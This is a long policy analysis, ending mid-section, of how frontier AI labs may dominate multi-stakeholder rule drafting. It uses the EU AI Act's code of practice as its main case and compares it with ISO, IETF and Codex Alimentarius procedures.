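# Designing multi-stakeholder drafting of AI rules so that frontier labs cannot dominate the final text

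## Why a few companies can dominate the drafting of AI rules

In multi-stakeholder drafting, companies, public officials, academics and civil society groups write a single set of rules together. Governments use it when a law can state an aim but not the technical steps that would meet it. For the most capable general-purpose AI models, the participating companies include the frontier labs that train those models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The rules bind these labs, which also know far more about the technology than anyone else taking part. That knowledge gives them a good chance of deciding what goes into the rules.

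### Why the law leaves the detail to others

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US Congress passes broad statutes and federal agencies turn them into specific rules. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is also broad. Companies with the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, identify and mitigate "systemic risks" (roughly, large-scale harms that come with the most advanced capabilities) and protect the models adequately against cyberattack. These duties do not specify which tests to run, how often to run them, or what result should stop a release.

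The EU usually fills such gaps with harmonised standards. A European standards body writes the standard at the European Commission's request, and once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply. For general-purpose models, the legislators instead chose a code of practice, a voluntary text that a company can follow to show that it meets its duties. Laura Caroli of the Washington think tank CSIS explains in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that they did so because AI safety is a young field, few companies had the expertise to manage these models, and the duties had to apply within 12 months, which ruled out the slower standards procedure. General-purpose AI also entered the negotiations late, so the legislators left the provisions on it thin, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents*.

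Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 116*, the code should reflect the state of the art and take in a diverse set of perspectives. The labs hold most of the knowledge of the state of the art, while the diverse perspectives have to come from everyone else. The law does not give the two groups equal standing. Under *Article 56*, the Commission's AI Office may invite all providers (the Act's term for companies that put a model on the market) to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society, academia and other industry "may support the process".

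### Information asymmetry and capture

Information asymmetry means that one party knows things that matter to the outcome and the others cannot find them out. A drafter who asks a lab whether a safety test is practicable is at this disadvantage. Political scientists and economists worry about information asymmetry because it can lead to capture, where an industry steers a rule away from the public interest and towards its own.

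People allege capture far more often than they prove it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard of proof. Anyone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest that critics could refute, then show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interests, that the industry intended the shift, and that it acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Showing that a rule suits an industry is not enough. As a caution, they cite an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to fight the new federal railroad commission, because it would come to share the railroads' views. Scholars have long quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but it shows only that one interested lawyer expected it.

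*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely where innovation is fast, information is unevenly shared and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI meets all three conditions. The article warns that lawmakers who rush to protect the public from technology may expose it to capture instead. That worry is fair but doesn't yet justify having no rules. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely fresh start, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces a rule's benefits but the public still gains from it. They think some weak capture exists almost everywhere and that safeguards can reduce it. Their cases come mostly from American agencies and not from AI, so it is unclear how far their conclusions apply here.

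### Four sources of leverage

The most obvious source of the companies' influence is unpublished technical knowledge. Suppose a draft would require labs to test each new model for its usefulness in building biological weapons, and to repeat the test after every major update. A lab replies that a proper test takes ten weeks and that the repeat would find nothing new. The lab may well be right, but the evidence is in its internal records, which a professor or civil servant cannot see.

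Much does stay in those internal records. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The mean score was 41, down 17 points in a year, though part of the fall may be because the team made some indicators stricter. Google, OpenAI and xAI were among six companies that scored zero for information about the model, such as its size and architecture. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), finds that companies tend to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks but disclose limited information about their methods, which matters for anyone drafting rules on testing.

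Tran and colleagues extracted the citations from 2,664 comments on 40 US federal AI dockets, the public files on proposed rules or requests for information. At equal length, comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses, and those from civil society groups 2.3 times as many. The study does not measure whether agencies listen to the comments, and its business category is much wider than the frontier labs. Still, it counts against the idea that companies win by giving officials more public evidence than others do. Any advantage the labs have probably comes from claims that nobody else can check, or from channels other than public comments.

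Staff time is another source of influence that is easy to underrate. The AI Office published the first draft of the EU's code on 14 November 2024 and set 28 November as the deadline for comments, with a week of discussions in between. A large lab can assign an engineer, a lawyer and a lobbyist to that work full time. A digital rights group may have one policy officer, who is also following several other laws. Spending gives some idea of the gap. In *Innovation or irrelevance*, SOMO, a Dutch group that campaigns against corporate power, estimated that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than EUR 35 million in 2025 on influencing all EU technology rules, not only the AI Act. Academics and civil society groups can join the European committee that writes the AI standards, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that few do, often because they lack the resources or don't know that they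 can.

The third reason is private access to the drafters. In the case of the EU's code, Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported for Euronews on an investigation by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. They found that the companies developing the large models had dedicated workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups, while others mostly took part by upvoting questions with emoji on an online platform. A Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and insisted that all participants had the same channels. The existence of a workshop for providers isn't in doubt, since CSIS described it at the time as a place to discuss whether proposed measures were feasible. That discussion is necessary, but when it happens in a closed session, people who could contradict a company's claims have no chance to reply.

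The last source of the companies' influence is the power to refuse to sign. A voluntary text has little effect without signatures. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) recounts that Meta announced in February 2025, months before the EU's code was final, that it would not sign. A drafter who badly wants the remaining companies to sign then has a motive to soften whatever they dislike.

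These advantages reinforce each other. Officials consult a lab because of what it knows, the lab has staff available to respond, and its opinion counts for more if officials are unsure whether it will sign.

Companies also exert influence outside the drafting process. Of the 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), 15 named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence and 9 named information management. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common kinds concerned public narratives and the evasion of existing laws. Neither study measures how much the influence changed any rule. But if agenda-setting matters as much as the experts believe, even a perfect drafting procedure could produce a weak text,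 because companies would have exerted their influence before drafting began.

### Influence and domination

Some influence by labs is legitimate, and the drafting process should allow it. Suppose a draft sets a threshold for training compute, and a lab notices that the formula counts the same computation twice. Anyone with the formula can check this, and fixing it improves the text.

Labs dominate the drafting when the text follows their wishes on a disputed point even though others gave good reasons against them and the drafting body has no better reasons for its choice. For example, a draft might require outside experts to evaluate a model before release, while the labs would rather use their own staff. Academics object that a company evaluating its own model has a motive to pass it. The next version makes outside evaluation optional, and nobody answers the academics' objection.

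The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2025) similarly forbids any single interest to dominate a standards process, and defines dominance as influence through "superior leverage, strength, or representation" that shuts out fair consideration of other viewpoints. Under either definition, a lab that wins an argument on its merits has not dominated the process. Domination is also easier to establish than capture, because it requires no proof of what the industry intended. The drafts, the comments and the reasons given for each change are enough evidence, if someone has kept them. Deciding which reasons were good still takes judgement, and people will disagree about it.

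The lab's claim about the ten-week test is awkward because the drafters cannot tell from what they see whether it is true. Acting on it would be a sensible correction if it is true, but would let the lab escape a duty if it is false or exaggerated.

Excluding the labs from drafting would be a mistake. Rules written without them may require measurements that nobody can take, or apply at a stage of training when the model does not yet do anything worth testing. Companies then comply only on paper or ignore the rule, and officials have to rewrite it. Regulators in close contact with the labs also learn about side effects they would not have foreseen, and firms tend to comply more readily with rules they helped draft.

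However, companies also call rules unworkable when they simply dislike them. Nemitz and Oueslati recall that Google once claimed it could not handle takedown requests under Europe's right to be forgotten, and now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. They add that car makers have long declared emission targets excessive and met them soon afterwards. This is an opinion piece with hand-picked examples, so it does not show how often such complaints are justified. The examples do show that a drafting body needs some way to check these claims besides asking the company.

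### Five procedures for comparison

Other fields have dealt with well-informed insiders for much longer.

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes voluntary technical standards on subjects from screw threads to quality management. Experts write the drafts in committees. National bodies, each the only organisation representing its country in ISO, nominate most of these experts. Each national body then has one vote on the text.

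The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocols that computers use to exchange data over the internet. Anyone can join its working groups, and people take part as individuals rather than as company delegates. The chairs judge whether a group has reached rough consensus, which means that it has addressed the objections, even if some members remain unsatisfied. A steering group of senior engineers then approves the result.

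Codex Alimentarius is a collection of international food standards, including limits on pesticide residues, under the joint authority of two UN agencies, the FAO and the WHO. Committees of government delegations work out the texts with advice from separate panels of scientists, while industry and consumer groups attend as observers. Member governments adopt the standards.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses climate research but makes no rules. Volunteer scientists write its reports. Government delegations then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while authors attend to keep it faithful to the underlying report.

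US notice-and-comment rulemaking produces binding federal regulations. An agency writes and publishes a proposal, takes comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues the final rule. The agency decides what the final rule says, though a court can strike it down.

These cases differ from AI mainly in who holds the knowledge and whether outsiders can see it. The IPCC's authors work mainly from published research, and no oil company can withhold the temperature record. An internet protocol is a public document that any competent engineer can implement and test. Many firms make screws, and customers can measure the screws they buy. Codex comes closest to the AI case, because its scientific panels rely heavily on unpublished safety studies from pesticide manufacturers, but toxicologists around the world can still spot a poor study. Some American agencies regulate thousands of firms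 and others only a few.

Only a few firms develop frontier AI, and they hold evidence about it that they have not published. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the EU's code but describes its safety chapter as relevant only to a "small number" of providers. Drafters also have less settled practice to rely on than in fields such as aviation. Commenting on the code's first draft, CSIS observed that people know and can measure what counts as an intolerable risk in aviation, while researchers are still studying frontier AI as it changes.

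### The test for a safeguard

A safeguard that works for screw thread standards may do nothing for AI rules, so each one should be checked for whether it would still work if about five companies (a rough figure, not a count) held most of the relevant knowledge. It helps to imagine that these companies agree with each other, publish nothing further and answer questions only when it suits them.

A rule that no single interest may dominate a committee may not limit the labs' influence if it is applied by counting participants. At the first plenary for the EU's code, which around 1,000 people attended, model providers made up 4 percent of participants, and academics and individual experts made up more than two-thirds. Yet anyone there who wanted to know whether a proposed measure would work on a frontier model might still have had to ask one of the same few companies.

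## How the EU's code for general-purpose AI was drafted

Drafting took a little over nine months, beginning with the plenary at which academics heavily outnumbered model providers. The Commission's AI Office put out a call for participants on 30 July 2024, and the plenary first met online on 30 September. From then on, its members worked in four groups. The AI Act called for the code to be ready by 2 May 2025. The Commission published the final text on 10 July, about ten weeks late and three weeks before the rules it explains took effect.

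### Structure and timetable

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists the four drafting groups and their leaders. One group handled transparency and copyright, which concern every provider of a general-purpose model. The other three dealt with assessing systemic risk, reducing it by technical means, and managing it inside the company, and their work applied only to providers of the most powerful models.

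The AI Office picked thirteen outside experts, partly for their expertise and independence, to serve as chairs and vice-chairs and write the text. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the group on technical measures, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance. Everyone else could comment, but the chairs decided what went into each draft.

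The chairs published three drafts for comment, on 14 November, 19 December and 11 March. Participants had two weeks to respond in writing to the first draft, almost four weeks (over Christmas) for the second, and 19 days for the third. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the opening consultation, which closed in September, drew 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second 336.

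The pace was hard on the drafters too. The chairs had 354 submissions to get through and only three weeks between the end of comments on the first draft and the publication of the second. In their opening statement to the second draft, they warned that they might not yet have dealt with passages that had not changed. A participant whose objection got no response in December therefore could not tell whether the chairs had rejected it or hadn't reached it.

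After comments on the third draft closed on 30 March, the chairs worked on the final version without publishing another draft. Outside pressure was heaviest during these months. Kroet reported that the US government's mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter objecting to the code, and Nemitz and Oueslati alleged that only a few leading US companies had seen the latest version.

The submission counts are a poor guide to who was heard. A two-paragraph comment and a long legal brief each count as one, and the counts leave out anything participants sent elsewhere. Google, for example, also wrote to national governments. An entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (Bundestag Lobbyregister, 2025), lists six papers, totalling 130 pages, that Google's German subsidiary sent to ministries and members of parliament between October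 2024 and February 2025. The longest, at 102 pages, went to the economics ministry on 15 January, the day comments on the second draft closed, so it may have been a copy of what Google sent the chairs. Member states sit on the AI Board, which had to assess the finished code alongside the AI Office, so sending papers to ministries was a second way to reach the people who would judge the text.

### Working groups and provider workshops

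Most participants met the chairs only in working group sessions, which followed each draft. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) describes sessions where people could give verbal feedback, question the chairs and answer interactive polls.

Participants quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* remember the meetings as more restrictive. They had to submit questions beforehand on Slido, an online polling tool, where other participants could upvote them. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular questions, though some sources said it occasionally avoided controversial ones. The meetings had no chat function, and people could not unmute themselves. Both accounts can be true, because participants could apply in advance for a speaking slot.

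Upvoting questions is a reasonable way to run a call with hundreds of people, but it suits this subject badly. The questions most likely to expose a weak claim are narrow and technical, such as whether a lab really needs ten weeks to run a certain test, and a general audience is least likely to vote for those.

Providers could also attend the working groups, and they had their own workshops with the chairs. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they had these workshops because the code was addressed mainly to them. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out and almost four weeks before the first working group sessions. A fourth round followed in late March.

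The reported invitation list included 15 US companies, nearly half of the total. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were on it, as was the French company Mistral AI. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise in which the AI Office let civil society in, which the Act did not require, and gave the providers direct access in return.

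That may have been a fair bargain if outsiders could find out what the providers told the chairs. In December 2024 the European Commission promised to send all plenary participants minutes of the provider workshops. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, nobody had distributed any by the following April. The Commission's general denial of favouritism, as quoted by Euronews, did not mention the minutes.

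### The April 2025 investigation

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published their investigation at the end of April 2025. They based it on interviews with people inside the process and on lobby papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had submitted to member state governments.

Participants said they had little notice to review drafts, and that deadlines to apply for a speaking slot sometimes fell before they had seen the document under discussion. The third draft was late, and they waited almost a month for it without any word from the AI Office. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council wanted to find allies and asked for a list of individual participants. She never got one, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked people up afterwards. Some civil society organisations had only one or two people following the whole process.

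Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own. They got only one, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the free expression group Article 19 recalled the drafters saying at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process. Others stayed because they feared the code would be even weaker without them.

Almost all the named interviewees had a stake in the outcome. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) confirms that two of its officers spoke to the investigators. The council represents authors whose books the labs may have used for training. The investigators are also campaigners. They quote none of the chairs, and the Commission had not replied before they published.

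The Commission's notices support some of the complaints about timing. In December it said the third draft would come out in the week of 17 February, but the draft appeared on 11 March. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the chairs were still planning extra workshops for civil society and downstream industry. Providers had already had several workshops by then.

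People outside the campaign groups were less critical. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some participants praised the process as inclusive but said its speed and the technical knowledge it required were barriers. The investigators also found that consultants helping the AI Office run the process had commercial ties to model providers. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two groups later took this to the European Ombudsman.

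In their lobby papers, Google and Microsoft used identical words to argue that the drafters should move large-scale illegal discrimination from the compulsory risks to the optional ones. The next draft made that change. The companies probably worked on the wording together or took it from a common source. Such coordination is legal and ordinary, and civil society groups also sent joint letters.

### Large-scale illegal discrimination

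Signatories must assess and mitigate each risk on the code's list of systemic risks, so the list determines much of what a frontier lab has to do. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination alongside cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, thought the entry was too narrow. CDT (2024) asked for "large-scale" to be removed because the term could make discrimination against small minorities a lower priority. It also objected to "illegal" because it is not yet fully clear how anti-discrimination law applies to these models.

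The chairs kept both words in the second draft and kept the risk compulsory. They gave the example of models used in automated decisions that affect large numbers of people. They also set out a weaker class of "additional risks for consideration", including privacy infringements and other threats to fundamental rights. Google and Microsoft wanted discrimination moved to that class.

By the third draft, only four risks were compulsory: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Discrimination appeared in an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration", as one example under fundamental rights. Signatories no longer had to treat it as a systemic risk in itself, though the chairs still listed discriminatory bias among the model tendencies that can give rise to systemic risks.

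The chairs wrote that they had limited the compulsory list to risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. They said some of the risks they removed were serious, but that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws, such as the data protection regulation, dealt with them better.

The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. Discrimination arguably falls outside that definition, because a weak model that screens job applications can discriminate as badly as a highly capable one. But CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the Act's recitals name harmful bias and discrimination among the examples of these risks. CDT thinks the chairs read the definition too narrowly, as if it required high capability to cause the harm.

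Both readings are defensible, but the chairs do not address the recital in their published explanation, although they cite it at the top of the same appendix. The change also affected more than the list. In a joint letter, CDT (2025) and other groups warned that outside assessors would examine only the risks a provider had identified, and that providers could decline to tell downstream developers about the rest.

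The final text restored some of what had been lost. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, signatories must now follow a structured process to identify systemic risks, starting with a list drawn from five broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights. Discrimination did not return to the short list of risks that every signatory must treat as systemic. A lab therefore has to consider whether its model poses a risk of discrimination, but it makes the first judgement on whether that risk is systemic.

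### Copyright due diligence

The companies resisted the copyright provisions more than anything else in the code. One person at a non-profit told the investigators that the pushback on external evaluation was "nothing compared to" the pushback on copyright. A provision in this part of the code concerned datasets that a lab gets from someone else. If the supplier scraped pirated books, the lab can end up training on them without visiting a piracy site itself.

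The second draft would have committed signatories to copyright due diligence when they acquired a dataset from a third party. For private datasets, they would seek assurances about the copyright status of the contents, lawful access to them and compliance with the legal exceptions, and check whether the assurances were plausible. If the assurances were insufficient, they would assess the dataset themselves using its description and a random sample. The draft explicitly did not require them to check every work.

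Google and Microsoft argued that the copyright measures would have reversed the burden of proof by making them "demonstrate proof of compliance". They were right that the measures involved paperwork, because the draft's performance indicators called for a record of every assurance and, except at small firms, of every assessment. But keeping a record of reasonable checks is much less demanding than proving that a dataset contains no infringing material.

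The third draft replaced all this with a single check. A signatory that mined works without the rightsholders' permission, using copies collected by others, would make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawler had followed robots.txt, a file in which website owners list the pages that crawlers should leave alone. The draft suggested looking at the supplier's website as one way to do this. The check would not detect pirated books, because a crawler can follow robots.txt on a piracy site.

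Corporate Europe Observatory is right that this was a large retreat, but it gets some details wrong. The second draft already repeatedly used "reasonable and proportionate efforts", so the main change was a shorter list of things a company had to find out, rather than the slide from due diligence to "reasonable efforts" that the organisation describes. The third draft also contains both a ban on copyright-infringing uses of the model and a promise to mitigate infringing output, although Corporate Europe Observatory says the promise replaced the ban. Signatories still had to prohibit infringing uses in their terms, except for models released under free and open-source licences. The weakening was in another clause, where "best efforts" to stop models reproducing training material became "reasonable efforts".

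The final code drops even the robots.txt question. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, lists five copyright measures, covering the company's policy, lawful access when crawling, respect for rights reservations, infringing output and complaints. None of them concerns datasets from third parties. Copyright law still applies to those datasets, and a recital in the European Commission's final chapter states that following the code does not amount to complying with that law. But a lab can now sign and follow the code without asking any supplier where its data came from.

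The chairs did not explain this change as they had the one on discrimination. Their introductory note to the copyright section of the third draft describes the section as a simplified and clearer version that keeps the core elements of the earlier drafts. The note does not mention that a duty to investigate had become a duty to ask about robots.txt.

### Whether the labs persuaded or pressured the drafters

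In both cases the companies asked for a change and got all or most of it. This could have happened because the labs pressured the drafters, because the labs were right, or because the chairs had independently reached the same view.

Google, Microsoft and Meta had a serious argument that the drafts went beyond the AI Act, since a code meant to explain legal duties should not create new ones. For example, the Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with copyright law but does not mention inspecting other people's datasets. The AI Office also had doubts about the list of systemic risks. It added a box to the second draft suggesting that the list might belong in official guidelines, because the definition of systemic risk has to be the same for companies that do not sign the code.

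Google also rejected the idea that it had the upper hand. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, it complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the model developers. The developers were clearly outnumbered, but the chairs did not decide by headcount. Google had a place in a small workshop, while most of the other stakeholders voted on questions in Slido.

The chairs presented the drafts as compromises between the views of many groups, including providers and civil society. Some changes in the third draft were inconvenient for the companies. Signatories would have to keep records of serious incidents for 36 months instead of 12, because stakeholders had found 12 too short. The chairs also extended protection against retaliation to workers at small firms that the EU's whistleblower directive does not cover. Other changes suited the providers, such as adding a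 grace period for finding outside assessors and dropping a requirement to define levels of risk on a scale comparable between companies.

They attached short explanations to many of these changes, which drafters often don't do. Most of the explanations credit unnamed "stakeholders," so readers usually cannot tell whether a request came from OpenAI or a consumer group.

The final safety chapter is also fairly demanding. In the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art". In their opening statement to that chapter, reproduced on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs acknowledged difficult trade-offs and challenging legal constraints, and called their own work the best framework of its kind in the world. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the European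 Parliament, gave a more detached assessment in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. He thought the Parliament's side had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that the providers had won important concessions.

Political pressure is another possible cause, and it could have had an effect without any lab changing a chair's mind. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) observed that the Commission's priorities had shifted towards competitiveness and cutting red tape since the Act was adopted. In February 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, promised that the code would create no extra burden. The drafters knew that the Commission would have to approve their text and that Meta's top lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes.

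The copyright provision looks worse for the process than the discrimination one. The chairs gave a legal reason for their change on discrimination that others could challenge, CDT challenged it, and the final text partly reversed the change. They published no comparable reason for dropping the copyright duty on third-party datasets. This does not prove that the labs dominated the drafting, because a good reason may have come up in a workshop or in legal advice from the AI Office. Workshop minutes that linked each request to the company that made it would have done much to settle the question.

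### The code on labelling AI-generated content

In 2025 the Commission began a second code under the AI Act, on marking and labelling AI-generated content such as deepfakes. Its consultation drew 187 submissions, fewer than half as many as the first code's opening consultation. Six independent experts wrote the text, compared with thirteen for the first code. They published drafts in December 2025 and March 2026, and the final version followed on 10 June 2026.

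The labelling code's clearest improvement on the general-purpose code was its timetable. The experts worked through two public drafts instead of three and left about three months between versions, whereas the chairs of the general-purpose code produced their second draft five weeks after their first. A small organisation with one policy officer has a better chance of keeping up at the slower pace. The frontier labs also had less of an advantage on this subject, because labelling duties fall on many businesses that use AI to make images or video as well as on the companies that train the models.

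Outside experts still wrote the drafts, and participants still commented on each one without voting on the wording. For both codes, the last public draft appeared in March, and the experts settled the final wording over the following months without releasing another version for comment.

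## Deciding who takes part and who votes

Giving participants a vote on the wording would be an obvious way to strengthen the EU's procedure, but the organisers would then have to decide who counts as a voter. ISO gives each country a vote, the IETF weighs individuals' arguments without voting, and Codex leaves the decision to governments. Companies have gained influence under all three rules, in different ways.

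### One country, one vote at ISO

ISO's experts write the first drafts, and later versions go to every member country. Each country forms its opinion in what the Bureau of Indian Standards, India's national body, calls a national mirror committee, where local companies, academics and officials follow the subject. For information technology, ISO shares a joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, with its electrical counterpart, the IEC. The committee's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026) reports more than 4,500 experts but only 47 participating national bodies.

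A draft standard needs the support of at least two-thirds of the participating members (national bodies that have committed to working on the subject) that vote. No more than a quarter of all votes may be negative, including votes from countries that stayed out of the committee's work. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons don't count.

Suppose 30 participating members return a ballot, with 20 in favour, 8 against and 2 abstaining. Abstentions do not count, which leaves 28 votes. The 20 in favour make up 71 percent, more than the required two-thirds, but the draft fails because the 8 against make up 28.6 percent, more than the permitted quarter. If one opponent changed sides, the result would be 21 to 7, with exactly a quarter against, and the draft would pass.

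When only participating members vote, the limit on negative votes is always harder to meet than the two-thirds requirement. The two-thirds requirement matters when other countries also vote, because it prevents countries that did none of the work from pushing a text through. If participating members split 10 to 6 in favor and another 20 countries all vote yes, only 17 percent of the votes are negative, but the draft fails because only 62.5 percent of participating members support it.

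The same arithmetic helps anyone who wants no standard at all. A vote of 20 to 6 passes, with 23 percent against. If three supporters abstain instead, the vote becomes 17 to 6, with 26 percent against, and the draft fails without any new opposition. A company with offices in many countries could block a text by persuading a few national committees that the matter needs more study, which would be much easier than persuading them to vote no.

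### Microsoft's file format at ISO

The best-known attempt to win an ISO vote involved Microsoft, which wanted Office Open XML (OOXML), its format for .docx files, to become a standard. Ecma International, an industry standards association, adopted OOXML in December 2006 and then submitted it to ISO and the IEC on a fast track. National bodies had five months to review about 6,000 pages.

The electorate changed during those months. About ten countries became participating members shortly before the ballot closed, and most of them voted yes. In Sweden, more than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee in time for its deciding meeting, which voted in favour. The Swedish national body annulled the result because one company had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained. Microsoft acknowledged that an employee had offered partners marketing support in connection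 with joining, and called the offer a mistake.

ISO announced these results for the two ballots:

| Ballot | Participating members in favour (at least 66.7% needed) | All votes against (at most 25% allowed) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | 17 of 32 (53%) | 18 of 69 (26%) | Failed |
| March 2008 | 24 of 32 (75%) | 10 of 71 (14%) | Passed |

The approval thresholds blocked the draft in the first vote, despite the new voters. Ecma then had to respond to several thousand comments and propose about 1,000 changes. Delegates met in Geneva for five days, which was far too short, so they discussed a small part of the changes and decided most of the rest in one written vote. National bodies had another month to reconsider their positions. Norway's switched to yes although most of its expert committee was opposed, and 13 of the committee's 23 members later resigned. The draft was approved,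 and four countries appealed and lost.

None of this proves that Microsoft bought the outcome. The format had real supporters, the text had improved between the ballots, and IBM, which backed a rival format, was also lobbying national bodies. But a company could add voters after it knew what they would be voting on. Closing the list of voters before the first draft went out would have prevented that.

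IBM's opposition also helped everyone else, because IBM had engineers who could read 6,000 pages and find the faults, and a commercial reason to publicise them. When all the frontier labs dislike a safety rule, there may be no rival company with a motive to do this.

### Rough consensus at the IETF

Adding voters doesn't help a company if nobody counts votes. The IETF's working groups, for example, discuss drafts on open mailing lists, and at meetings the chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against an option, which lets them gauge support without a count.

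Pete Resnick, an IETF veteran, explained the reasoning behind rough consensus in 2014 in RFC 7282, *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*. (RFCs are the IETF's numbered documents.) A group has addressed an objection when it understands the point and has a reason to go ahead regardless. Resnick concludes that rough consensus, unlike an election, doesn't depend on how many people take each side. If a hundred people support a proposal and five oppose it, there may be no rough consensus, because the five may have found a flaw that nobody has answered. If five support it and a hundred oppose it, there may still be rough consensus, because the hundred may only be repeating a point that the group has already addressed.

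Counting repeated objections only once is a strong defence against a group that outnumbers the others. Suppose a hundred lab employees write to a mailing list that outside testing before release is unworkable, and five academics reply with a practical way to do it. The hundred messages count as one objection, which the academics have answered.

Suppose one engineer from a lab writes that the academics' method breaks down on the largest models, and that the evidence is confidential. The chairs have to decide whether the group has addressed an objection it can't examine. If they accept the objection, one employee with an unverifiable claim has outweighed everyone else, but if they dismiss it, they may write a bad rule.

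Employers also matter at the IETF, even though people are supposed to take part as individuals. Writing a protocol takes months, and someone has to pay for the time and travel. Cisco, Huawei, Ericsson, Juniper and Google have employed many of the people who write the documents. The committee that selects the IETF's leaders limits how many of its members may share an employer, but a company can send as many people as it likes to a working group.

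In early 2025 the IETF set up a working group on AI preferences, which put companies that run AI crawlers and their critics on the same mailing list. The group was to extend robots.txt with a standard way for websites to state whether automated systems may use their content for purposes such as training AI models. Its editors came from Google, Mozilla and Open Future, a European think tank. Separating AI from ordinary search was difficult, since a search engine can use the same page for both its index and an AI-written answer. The companies that run the crawlers know how a page is used after collection, which most publishers can only guess.

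The group planned to finish by August 2025 but missed the date, and participants were still arguing about the basic categories late that year. Taking objections seriously causes some delay, but the delay hurts publishers more than crawler operators, because crawlers keep collecting pages while publishers have no agreed signal to send them. Rough consensus works better among engineers who all want a working protocol than in a group where one party would be content with no agreement.

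### Governments and their delegations at Codex

Observers at Codex can speak and submit papers, but only member governments can vote. The rules of procedure require members to make every effort to reach consensus on a standard and allow a vote only when that fails. A simple majority of the votes cast then decides.

In July 2012 Codex had to use this last resort to decide on residue limits for ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. Elanco, then part of Eli Lilly, sold it. The United States wanted Codex to adopt limits that a scientific committee had proposed and considered safe, while the EU and China, which banned the additive, did not. After years of stalemate the limits passed by 69 votes to 67, with 7 abstentions. If one supporter had voted against them, the vote would have tied and the limits would have failed.

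The EU kept its ban, so the vote produced a standard without settling the dispute. The exporting countries still had good reason to want the standard, because the World Trade Organization uses Codex standards as a reference in trade disputes. An AI drafting body that falls back on a bare majority should expect a similar result, with the losing side seeing the text as belonging only to the winners.

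Restricting industry to observer status limits its influence less than it seems to, because each government chooses its own delegation and can include company staff. *Cracking the Codex*, a 1993 report by Britain's National Food Alliance, found that about a quarter of participants at Codex meetings between 1989 and 1991 represented industry and about 1 percent represented public interest groups. Nestlé had more representatives than most countries.

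Those figures are more than 30 years old and are not a reliable guide to Codex today. A company employee in a government delegation does not decide how the government votes. But unlike an observer, the employee hears the delegation's internal discussion and can advise the official who does decide. Outsiders could update the figures, because Codex meeting reports list participants and their affiliations.

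### The EU's change to ETSI's rules

European standards bodies differ in how they combine company and national participation. CEN, which covers most subjects, and CENELEC, which covers electrical ones, are made up of national bodies. ETSI, the telecommunications institute, admits companies directly and has given larger ones more votes. In its 2022 standardisation strategy, the European Commission complained that some multinationals had more votes at ETSI than the bodies representing whole countries.

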